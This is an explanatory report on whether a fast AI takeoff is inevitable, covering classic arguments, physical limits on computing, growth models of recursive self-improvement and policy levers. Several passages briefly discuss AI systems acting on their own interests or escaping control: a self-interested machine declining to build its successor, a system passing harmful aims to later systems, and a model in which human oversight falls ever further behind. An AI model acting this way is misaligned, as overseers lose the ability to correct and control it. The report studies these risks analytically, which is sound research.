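# Whether a fast AI takeoff is inevitable, and which choices could slow, shape or avert it

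## What is a fast AI takeoff, and what would it mean for one to be inevitable?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. A slow or "soft" takeoff lasts years or decades. A fast or "hard" one lasts months or less, too short a time for institutions to respond while it happens. The idea that a fast takeoff must follow once machines can do research dates from the 1960s. Whether that is true has become a practical question because AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of those companies.

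A fast takeoff would come from a feedback loop. AI systems do part of the work of AI research, which produces better AI systems, and these do more of the work or do it faster. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, however much humans are involved. If it is strong enough, it produces an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of advances into months or less.

Writers use these terms loosely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some definitions of recursive self-improvement would fit almost any technology in history, while another covers only a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. That is a far stronger condition than years of progress compressed into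 months.

A simple calculation from a 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) in *The Singularity*, shows how a singularity could arise in theory. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the chip designers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the chips. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that a singularity can occur only if the generation time, the time each round of improvement takes, shrinks towards zero, but that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching a singularity. Proving that AI capability cannot become infinite therefore does not rule out a fast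 takeoff.

The loop can run through software or through hardware. Software covers the algorithms, data and code used to train and run models. When an AI system finds a better training method, the company can train an improved model and put it to work on the next problem almost as soon as training ends. The training run is the main delay, and Chan and colleagues put it at three months or more for some current models. Hardware is slower, because designing new chips, manufacturing them and building data centres takes years. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates improvements in chip technology from growth in chip production, and places the longest delays in production, which requires new factories.

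Whether a fast takeoff happens therefore depends mainly on software. If better software can keep the loop accelerating on existing machines, the takeoff could be over before a new chip factory opens. The companies now employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, provided that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's.

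Speed matters because legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, as Chan and colleagues note, and would come too late if work on them began only once the dangerous capabilities had arrived. At ten times today's rate of progress, ten years' worth of advances would occur in the year it took to pass a law. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and that people would have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. A slow takeoff might raise many of the same problems, but people would have time to notice a mistake and correct it.

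### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the case for an intelligence explosion its classic form. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
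4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and it would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth does not follow from the third, because it changes "could" to "would". That change depends on several assumptions that Good does not state. The machine, or whoever controls it, has to want a successor. Each improvement has to make the next one easy enough that the gains do not dwindle. The rounds of improvement have to be short, or the "explosion" could take a century. Cunningham and colleagues quote the same passage and reply that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the loop has to wait for an input that AI cannot supply.

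Good was certain about what would follow once the machine was built, but he called its construction within the twentieth century only "more probable than not".

Good had also used "unquestionably" in an earlier, less famous essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), which deals with some of these gaps. He imagined that people would build a machine with the latent intelligence of "the baby Newton", educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. There would then unquestionably be an "explosive" development in science, he wrote, meaning progress far faster than any science had yet seen. In this version, a human request starts the explosion. Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely, and that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He suggested letting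 the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

### Chalmers's version and its exceptions

Chalmers restated the argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" to mean a machine of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" to mean superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that AI will exist before long, that AI+ will follow soon after, and that AI++ will follow soon after that. He concludes that there will be superintelligence before too long, and qualifies both the premises and the conclusion with "absent defeaters".

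A reader could accept every premise of the argument and still expect a slow takeoff, because "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers does think that "within years" would be a reasonable guess for the later steps.

The argument depends mostly on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He admits that this may fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might produce only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains would level off about 21% above the starting point, too low for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers doubts that returns would diminish this way, since small differences in design ability among humans already seem to make large differences to what they design. He based this on intuition,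 before there was any AI research data to test it.

The qualifications matter more for the question of inevitability. Chalmers defines a defeater as "anything that prevents intelligent systems (human or artificial) from manifesting their capacities" to create intelligent systems. His candidates are "disasters, disinclination, and active prevention". A nuclear war would be a disaster. People might also not want to build such machines, or might decide that an intelligence explosion would be bad and prevent the research, for which Chalmers mentions legal, financial and military means. The machines could be unwilling too, either because their designers made them so or because, like Good's selfish machine, they judged that a successor was not in their interest.

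Chalmers thinks that "the most likely defeaters are motivational", meaning that the most likely obstacles to an intelligence explosion lie in what people or machines want. He ranks obstacles of this broad kind above limits on intelligence itself, but he is not confident that any will appear, and he does not find it obvious that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. He also considers the reply that an explosion needs only one AI+ that greatly values creating still greater AI+. He concedes that an explosion may well be inevitable if such a system comes first, but other systems that exist before it may be able to hold it back. On this account, a takeoff that could be stopped at first might later become unstoppable.

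Prinz (2013) sums up Chalmers's position as "likely, but not quite inevitable". That is a fair summary of the logic, but "not quite" makes the exceptions sound minor, when they include the people concerned deciding not to go ahead.

### Four claims in one word

People who call a fast takeoff inevitable may mean that physical law requires it, that physical law permits it, that present incentives make it likely, or that nobody could stop it, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

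If physical law required a takeoff, it would happen whatever anyone chose, as an eclipse does. To show this, someone would have to derive from accepted physics that machines able to do research must do it, and must succeed at an ever faster rate. Neither Good nor Chalmers attempts this. Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is extrapolated from past trends in technology rather than derived from physics.

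It is much easier to argue that physical law permits a takeoff than that one is inevitable. The evidence concerns the limits that physics sets on computation and energy, and how far below them brains and present computers operate. Chalmers grants that physics rules out endless growth, but he sees little reason to think that human intelligence is near the maximum. If he is right, intelligence could improve a great deal, but that would not show how quickly it could improve or that people always build whatever they can.

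To say that a fast takeoff is likely under present incentives is to make a forecast, which can change when the incentives do. The forecast depends on the strength of the feedback loop, what companies are trying to do, and measurements of how much AI already speeds up their research. One such measurement is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that METR published it in November 2026 after Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence. Expert surveys also carry some weight, though less. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, cites a 2023 survey in which 53% of the machine learning researchers who responded gave an intelligence explosion at least an even chance. The survey defined this as technological progress speeding up more than tenfold in less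 than five years, but a fast takeoff could be faster than that, and the answers predate the systems that now do much of the coding. Hastings-Woodhouse holds that the probability depends partly on human choices, above all on whether companies decide to automate AI research.

The claim that nobody could stop a takeoff is about power and cooperation, so the relevant evidence is historical and political. It includes whether societies have held back other profitable technologies, how many actors would have to agree, whether they could detect cheating, and how long the restraint would have to last. Chalmers recounts that cadets and staff at the West Point military academy agreed that the US government would not try to prevent the creation of AI, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power created it first. This is the standard arms race argument, and it is a serious one,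 but it shows only that one country acting alone would be unwilling to stop. It does not settle what several countries could do together if each could check on the others. Even a restraint that eventually failed could still matter if it turned a takeoff of months into one of years.

If a fast takeoff were physically necessary, the other three claims would also be true, but none of them implies physical necessity. Even if a fast takeoff is likely, people may still be able to act, just as a council can put up traffic lights at a busy junction where a crash is probable. Showing that no law of nature requires a fast takeoff does not show that one is unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues similarly note that AI research may become automatable without becoming automated, since slow adoption or regulation could keep humans in the work.

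### How strong is the evidence for a policy?

Even if choices can affect a takeoff, it is hard to know what a particular choice would do, because nobody has tested a policy on a real one. The support for any proposal is therefore indirect, and this report sorts it into four grades.

| Evidence grade | What lies behind the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed in AI | Someone has tried the policy, or something close to it, on AI companies | Voluntary reporting gives outsiders a partial view of automated research. Some companies already publish figures, but Chan and colleagues find the coverage incomplete and uneven. |
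| Observed in other technologies | The policy has a record in another industry | Public supervisors can keep watch on private firms from close by. Chan and colleagues point to nuclear and banking regulators in the United States. |
| Modelled | The effect follows from a mathematical model | A fixed minimum delay between AI generations would prevent a singularity in Ord's model, though growth could still be faster than exponential. |
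| Argued only | Someone has given reasons, without a trial or a model | A legal limit on how far AI capabilities may rise in a given period would slow a takeoff. Chan and colleagues list such limits among the options for governments. |

The grades measure how well people know a policy's effect, not how large the effect is. Voluntary reporting has the best evidence in the table but does not by itself slow anything. A limit on capability gains might slow a takeoff greatly, but it would first need a measure of capability that regulators could enforce and companies could not easily game.

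## Does any physical law require or forbid a fast takeoff?

A physical law describes how one state of a system leads to another, or sets a limit that no system can exceed. An astronomer can use Newton's laws and the present positions and speeds of the Sun, Earth and Moon to calculate the date of the next eclipse. Nobody can do the same for an AI takeoff. Physical laws deal with quantities such as mass, charge, energy and entropy, and have no terms for research budgets, training runs or a company's decision to let its models design their successors. The same laws would hold whether AI research stopped tomorrow or sped up a hundredfold, so the laws alone cannot require either.

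### The objection from determinism

If determinism is true, the laws of physics and the exact present state of the world together fix everything that will happen, including whether there is a fast takeoff. Trying to prevent one can then seem pointless. Ancient philosophers called this the idle argument: if a sick man is fated to recover, he need not call a doctor.

The argument fails because it ignores that people's choices can cause the outcome, even if earlier events determined those choices. The man may recover because he called the doctor, in which case he would have died if he had not called. Similarly, suppose physics determines that governments will agree to limit automated AI research, and that the takeoff lasts ten years as a result. The takeoff would still have been faster without the agreement, even though earlier events determined both the agreement and the debate before it.

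Determinism also gives no reason to expect a fast takeoff rather than a slow one, because it would make whatever happens equally inevitable, including a successful ban if there is one. A forecaster who believes in determinism still has to study budgets, chips and politics. The same is largely true if the laws of physics yield only probabilities, as quantum mechanics does on the usual reading, since those probabilities also depend on what people do.

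### The energy cost of computing

Physics limits what computers can do, and a fast takeoff would be much harder if today's machines were close to those limits. The best-known limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lloyd explains why erasing a bit releases heat in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. The basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so the erased information isn't destroyed but moves into the random motion of molecules, as heat.

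The limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, loses information whenever the output is 0, because three different pairs of inputs produce that result. A NOT gate loses none, since anyone who knows the output also knows the input. According to Lloyd, Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done using only reversible steps, which lose no information, so in principle computing need not give off heat. But real machines make errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, which does give off heat.

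Current chips are nowhere near Landauer's limit. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, a processor for training and running AI models, is now in full production. NVIDIA gives a preliminary peak speed of 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and assumes 1,800 watts for each GPU in one of its systems. Dividing the power by the speed gives about 1.0 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation.

Comparing this with Landauer's limit requires assuming how many bits an operation erases. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assume ten. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, which erases eight bits, and they round up to allow for intermediate steps. Erasing ten bits takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so the chip uses about 3.6 million times the minimum.

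The gap narrows under the less generous assumption used in the lower rows of the table, that every transistor switch erases one bit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that even a highly efficient chip would have to switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation.

| Operation | Bits erased (assumed) | Landauer minimum | Rubin GPU at peak speed | Ratio |
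|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 10 | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 1.0 × 10⁻¹³ J | 3.6 million |
| 4-bit | 30 | 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 600,000 |
| 4-bit | 3,000 | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 6,000 |

Ho and colleagues cite a finding that the number of operations per joule has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000. At that pace, chips would need more than thirty years to close even a 6,000-fold gap, and nearly sixty to close a gap of 3.6 million. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gave a similar range of 15 to 60 years for the processors of its time. Most of that spread came from the same uncertainty about how many bits a computation discards.

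Engineers will probably meet other obstacles first. Ho and colleagues also estimated a practical efficiency ceiling for current types of chip by adding up the energy needed to switch the transistors and charge the wires between them. Their central estimate is about 200 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, a leading chip when they wrote, though the true figure could easily be five times higher or lower. By NVIDIA's figures, Rubin performs only about 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100, so most of the possible improvement remains. The estimate leaves out optical, analogue and reversible computers, so the ceiling could differ for them.

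Some critics expect hardware progress to stop much sooner. Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, bases his case against artificial general intelligence on "the physical reality of computation". In FirstMark's podcast *The End of GPU Scaling?*, he claims that GPUs will not improve meaningfully, citing diminishing returns and the overhead of moving data in and out of memory.

He is right that memory is a serious constraint. Fetching a single bit from memory takes about thirty times as much energy as a whole 16-bit operation, according to figures collected by Ho and colleagues, and *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) finds that chips use more energy on communication than on computation. The small gain from the H100 to Rubin also fits his view, although NVIDIA projects that its new systems will produce up to ten times as much text per megawatt as the previous generation on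 one large model. Dan Fu, the other guest on the podcast, replied that software does not yet use all the capacity of existing chips.

This is a disagreement about engineering and cost, and no law of physics settles it. If Dettmers is right, better chips will add little to the feedback loop, but better software could still get more out of existing chips.

### Limits on speed and signalling

Other limits concern how fast matter can compute, regardless of how much energy it uses. In 1962 Hans Bremermann proposed a maximum of *Mc*²/*h* bits per second for a processor of mass *M*, where *c* is the speed of light and *h* is Planck's constant. For one kilogram this is about 10⁵⁰ bits per second. *Bremermann's limit in cGh-physics* (2009) argues that gravity imposes a lower maximum, about 10⁴³ bits per second, on any processor that performs operations one at a time, whatever its mass.

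Lloyd notes that critics say Bremermann misread the uncertainty principle, and he derives a limit differently. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy *E* needs at least π*ħ*/2*E* seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where *ħ* is *h*/2π. It can therefore perform at most 2*E*/π*ħ* operations per second. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer counts as energy, the limit is about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the energy among many processors does not raise the total, because each then runs more slowly.

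Nobody is likely to build such a machine. Its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, at more than 500 million kelvins, and removing its errors would take about as much power as the Sun emits. For a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd calculates a limit of about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs would perform at most 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second. Even if each of those counts as a thousand elementary steps, the site falls short of Lloyd's figure for one kilogram by a factor of more than 10¹⁶.

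The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a computer can communicate. Ho and colleagues calculate that light travels only 16 centimetres during one tick of the H100's clock, so parts that must exchange data at every tick have to sit close together. This limit hardly matters for a takeoff, because a signal at light speed could travel halfway round the Earth in less than a tenth of a second and make almost 40 million such trips in a month. Training runs and experiments take far longer, and they are likely to set the minimum length of each round of improvement.

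Davidson and colleagues tried to estimate how much room for improvement all the limits leave. They think AI could gain a factor of about 10⁶ from chip technology as it nears Landauer's limit, about 10⁵ from making more chips with energy captured on Earth, and about 10¹³ from better software.

The software figure is the weakest. It starts from a guess that training a future model would take 100,000 times as many operations as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. The three then add a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹², on the grounds that the brain is far from the best possible learner. They call the work a rough research note and warn that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reached any physical limit.

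Because the limits are finite, they rule out a singularity in computing power. A machine with a finite amount of energy cannot perform infinitely many operations in a second. Ord points out that some other measures could go to infinity without breaking any physical law. For example, if a system stopped making mistakes, the average time between its failures would be infinite.

However, the limits are too high to prevent a fast takeoff soon. Even if chips became a thousand times more efficient, they would still use more energy than Landauer's minimum on every assumption in the table. The limits don't cause a takeoff either, since they were just as high in 1900, when nobody was building electronic computers.

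### Moore's law and the law of accelerating returns

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, and with it computing power, doubles about every two years. Lloyd calls it "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and its history supports his view.

The doublings in Moore's law took steadily more research effort. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports a calculation by Bloom and colleagues (2020) that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Keeping up the same pace therefore took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, so the effort required doubled roughly every ten years. The industry kept up by hiring more researchers and spending more money. If it had frozen its research effort in 1971, the doublings would have slowed down, but Landauer's limit would not have changed.

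Chip companies also used the law as a shared target. From the 1990s the industry drew up joint roadmaps of what future generations of chips would need and when, so that makers of machines, materials and design tools could work towards the same dates. The prediction came true partly because so many firms planned around it. Later plans have been more modest. Ho and colleagues report that, in the 2022 edition of the industry's roadmap, the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. That would fit about 1.6 times as many transistors on a flat chip, whereas doubling every two years would give about 180 times as many over the same fifteen years.

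Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns extends the idea to technology in general: each advance helps to produce the next, so the rate of progress keeps rising. Kurzweil believed that long-run data already showed doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent also grows exponentially. But a trend that fits past data may not continue. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, largely because people chose to have fewer children, and the population is now a little over eight billion.

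Kurzweil, though closely associated with the word "singularity", doubted that a literal one would occur. Ord quotes his objection that a finite world could hardly yield "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing". Kurzweil preferred doubly exponential growth partly because it stays finite at every date, but it could still produce a fast takeoff.

Moore's law held for decades, although no law of nature required it, because enough companies had reasons to pay for it. A fast takeoff could come about in the same way. Thorstad thinks the growth rates behind the singularity hypothesis have far too little support, but he does not claim they are physically impossible. He argues that supporters of the hypothesis need to give strong evidence for those rates, and that showing such growth is possible is not enough.

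People who are confident that a fast takeoff will not happen also need evidence. The absence of a physical law requiring a takeoff is not evidence, because there would be no such law even if one were ten months away.

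## What must be true of the feedback loop for progress to run away?

Physics doesn't determine how fast a takeoff would be, so the speed depends on the feedback loop. Chan and colleagues model that loop with an equation economists use to describe how research effort turns into progress. In this model, progress runs away only if better software adds to the research workforce faster than new ideas become harder to find.

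### The standard model

The equation follows software quality, *A*, which is how much AI capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing hardware. If a new method lets a company run twice as many copies of the same system on the same chips, *A* has doubled. With *E* standing for the amount of research labour, the speed at which *A* rises is

*dA*/*dt* = *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

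(1/*A*) · *dA*/*dt* = *E*^λ / *A*^β

The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to more research labour. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If it is below 1, the gain is smaller, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves each time *A* doubles.

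While humans do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, *E* depends on the software. A company with a fixed stock of compute, *C*, can run a number of AI researchers proportional to *C* × *A*, because better software lets the same chips run more of them. Putting *CA* in place of *E* gives

(1/*A*) · *dA*/*dt* = *C*^λ · *A*^(λ−β)

Each time *A* doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates when λ is greater than β. Chan and colleagues write this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β. The ratio is roughly the number of times software doubles each time research labour doubles.

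Here *r* always means the ratio, but Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both pass 1 at the same point, but their values usually differ. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.

The table shows three cases, all with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes twelve months.

| Progress | β | *r* | Months taken by each of the first five doublings | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
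| Fading | 1.5 | 0.67 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 135 |
| Steady | 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 |
| Accelerating | 0.5 | 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 |

In the accelerating case, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many such intervals add up to 41 months, at which point *A* becomes infinite. In the fading case, *A* never stops growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

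Using averages of very uncertain estimates of λ and β, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and the equation would reach infinity at about 19 months. They treat the infinity as the point where the model breaks down, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. They also expect *r* to fall below 1 eventually, as progress nears physical and computational limits.

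Real improvements do not arrive as smoothly as the equation implies. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models them as separate ideas that arrive at random times. The condition for a singularity stays the same, but its date becomes uncertain. With the values that Chan and colleagues use, and ideas big enough to double *A*, the singularity has a 90% chance of arriving in about 10 to 32 months. With many small ideas, the range is much narrower. Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts.

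The model is more about efficiency than intelligence. Ord says it describes a "labour explosion", because a rise in *A* means more AI researchers rather than cleverer ones. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because developers could also use the research to make their systems more intelligent.

### Solomonoff's four years

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an early model of this kind in 1985. In Ord's retelling, it matches Yudkowsky's later calculation. In both, the AI researchers speed up as the chips they improve get faster, so successive doublings of computing speed take 2, 1, ½ years and so on, and the speed reaches infinity after four years.

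This result requires every doubling to take half as long as the one before, without end. That could fail in two ways. New ideas might become harder to find, a possibility the example leaves out by in effect setting β to 0. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, the singularity would still come, after just under seven years instead of four. Alternatively, some step might take a minimum time. If making a new generation of chips always took at least six months, the doublings would take 2, 1, ½, ½, ½ years and so on. After four years computers would be 16 times as fast, and from then on they would become four times as fast every year, but they would never become infinitely fast. The singularity therefore depends on the assumption that a round of improvement has no minimum length.

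Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supposed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that someone spent a fixed sum each year on machines that did computer science. Once these machines matched the human research community, costs would halve every two years. His equations reached infinity after roughly 4½, 11 or 21½ years, depending on the spending. The slowest case had a hundredth of the fastest's spending but took less than five times as long.

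Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally either. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down. He thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case. His critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. Until then, that fall had depended on radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits.

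### Generation time and Ord's theorem

In the standard model, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is true only because the model raises *A* to a fixed power. Suppose instead that *dA*/*dt* = *f*(*A*), where *f* is any function that stays positive. The time to reach infinity from a starting level *A*₀ is the integral of 1/*f*(*A*) from *A*₀ to infinity, and a singularity occurs only if that integral is finite.

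For *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A* the integral is infinite, so *A* remains finite at every date. This function could describe *A* researchers who each contribute a little more as their number grows, because they learn from each other. If *A* starts at 2, it still reaches about 27 quadrillion after four units of time, whereas exponential growth at the same initial rate would reach 32.

Few smooth equations behave this way, but AI improves in rounds rather than smoothly. The length of one round, called the generation time, can be seconds when an AI system rewrites the software that surrounds a model and directs its work, months when a company trains a new model, and decades when engineers develop a new way of making chips.

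Suppose *A* starts at 2, every round takes the same time, and each round adds *A*². *A* is 6 after one round, 42 after two, 1,806 after three, and more than three million after four. The corresponding smooth equation, *dA*/*dt* = *A*², would reach infinity halfway through the first round. With rounds, *A* never reaches infinity, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

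A singularity is possible only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. With *T*ₙ as the length of round *n* and Δ*A*ₙ as the gain in that round, Ord's theorem is:

*A*(*t*) has a singularity if and only if Σ*T*ₙ converges and Σ Δ*A*ₙ diverges to +∞.

The lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite time (he calls this the Zeno condition), and their gains must add up to more than any finite amount (the boundlessness condition).

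The rounds must shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to have a limit. If they take 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year and so on, the first million take more than 14 years and the total has no limit. If they take 1, ¼, ⅑ and ¹⁄₁₆ of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into 20 months. The roboticist Hans Moravec found the same threshold when he improved on Solomonoff's model. A singularity occurs if computer speed rises with the square of the number of rounds, but not if it rises linearly.

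Doing well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. Growth can be extremely fast without a singularity, and a singularity can be slow to arrive. Ord gives an example of a slow one, in which round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 as long as the first and adds 1/*n* to *A*, which is just enough for a singularity. If the first round lasts a year, the singularity is about a century away, and *A* rises by only about 69 in the first fifty years.

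Li and colleagues reached a similar result by adding a delay to the standard equation. An improvement adds to the research workforce only after the company deploys it, so they made research labour depend on software quality some months earlier. In their model, any fixed delay, however short, prevents a singularity for every value of *r*. If *r* is above 1, growth is still doubly exponential in the long run.

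The delay can shrink, however. A developer can use an efficiency gain to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time, provided it can split the work across enough chips. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, starts from an estimate that software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. In its analysis, retraining raises that to six, because one doubling goes into shortening the training runs, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

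Retraining slows progress more if training runs are still long when full automation arrives. In a toy model that starts with a 100-day training run and progress ten times as fast as today's, the singularity takes about 16 months with retraining, compared with about 5 without it. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs become shorter first or developers can make large gains without retraining.

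These calculations allow training times to keep shrinking, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If they can't, there will be no singularity. The minimum might still be as short as weeks or days, which would allow a fast takeoff.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks a takeoff might go through four phases if generation time has a minimum and each round raises *A* by the same proportion. Suppose, for example, that each round raises *A* by half and that AI gradually shortens a round from a year to a month.

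1. Human researchers set the pace. *A* grows exponentially, by half each year.
2. AI does more of the work and the rounds become shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Each round now takes a month and cannot get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but *A* rises about 130-fold a year.
4. *A* approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The ceiling could come from the type of hardware or algorithm, a lack of training data, or flaws in the first system, so it might be well below the limits of intelligence. Ord finds the pattern "quite plausible", but that view rests on his judgement about how training and research work. Nobody has observed these phases in a real takeoff.

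### Why growth without a singularity can still be too fast

In the third phase of that example, *A* grows more in one year than it would have in eleven years of human research, yet the curve is an ordinary exponential. A law that took a year to pass would be far out of date by the time it passed.

Outsiders could not reliably tell from early data which kind of growth they were seeing. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would be about 310 times its starting value after a year, but it would never reach a singularity. Whether a singularity lies ahead depends on how the loop behaves at every later level, which nobody can learn from one stretch of data. For the same reason, a measured *r* above 1 is evidence for an explosion but does not prove that one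 has begun.

Ord is more doubtful about an explosion than this mathematics might suggest. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he argues that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause one, though he still finds the possibility credible. But he thinks a temporary speed-up could also be dangerous. AI capabilities might advance faster than safety research, and a system with harmful aims could pass them on to its successors. If five years of progress happened in one, the smaller accidents that usually lead to regulation might never occur. And a company one year behind when its rival's progress took off could soon be many years behind in capability.

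People could lose control of AI systems even without a singularity. Li and colleagues constructed a case in which AI capability grows only exponentially and developers shift nearly all of their AI labour into oversight over time, but oversight still falls further and further behind. They chose values that make oversight research respond less to extra labour and become harder more quickly, so the case shows that this can happen, not that it is likely.

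### When a measure goes to infinity but ability does not

Whether growth looks explosive also depends on what *A* measures. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Switching between a measure and its logarithm can change whether growth is faster than exponential, but it can't create or remove a singularity, because if either becomes infinite, so does the other.

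With other pairs of measures, one can become infinite while the other stays finite. If a system with a 99% success rate stopped making mistakes, the average time between its failures would become infinite, but its success rate would rise only to 100%. The system would be no better at any harder task that the test left out.

Ord applies this to METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete by how long they take a human. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's test, however long the task, but it might still be poor at learning from experience or producing original ideas. Computing efficiency, the quantity in the standard model, has the same problem. Even with unlimited effective compute, a system might stop improving at tasks where no program can check its answers.

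So a singularity in one of these measures would not show that AI had become infinitely capable, or even better than humans at everything. It also might not shorten the next round of improvement, since a more reliable system does not necessarily do research faster.

### What outsiders could change

The exponents λ and β largely reflect how hard AI research is, so no government can set them by law. But governments and other outsiders could change the amount of compute, the automated share of research and the generation time, each of which has a different effect in the equations.

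Compute affects the speed of the loop but not whether it accelerates. In the table's accelerating case, halving the compute would double the length of every interval and move the singularity from 41 months to 82, but *r* would still be 2. Ord mentions limiting how much compute AI systems may use, or how much text they may process, while doing AI research.

Whether progress accelerates can depend on how much of the research is automated. Suppose that AI does a share *s* of the research, a fixed number of people do the rest, and each doubling of *A* multiplies total research labour by 2^*s* instead of 2. Growth then accelerates only if *s* is greater than 1/*r*, so when *r* is 2, AI must do more than half of the research. If the research could not continue until the people had finished their part, they would eventually limit its pace unless AI did all of it.

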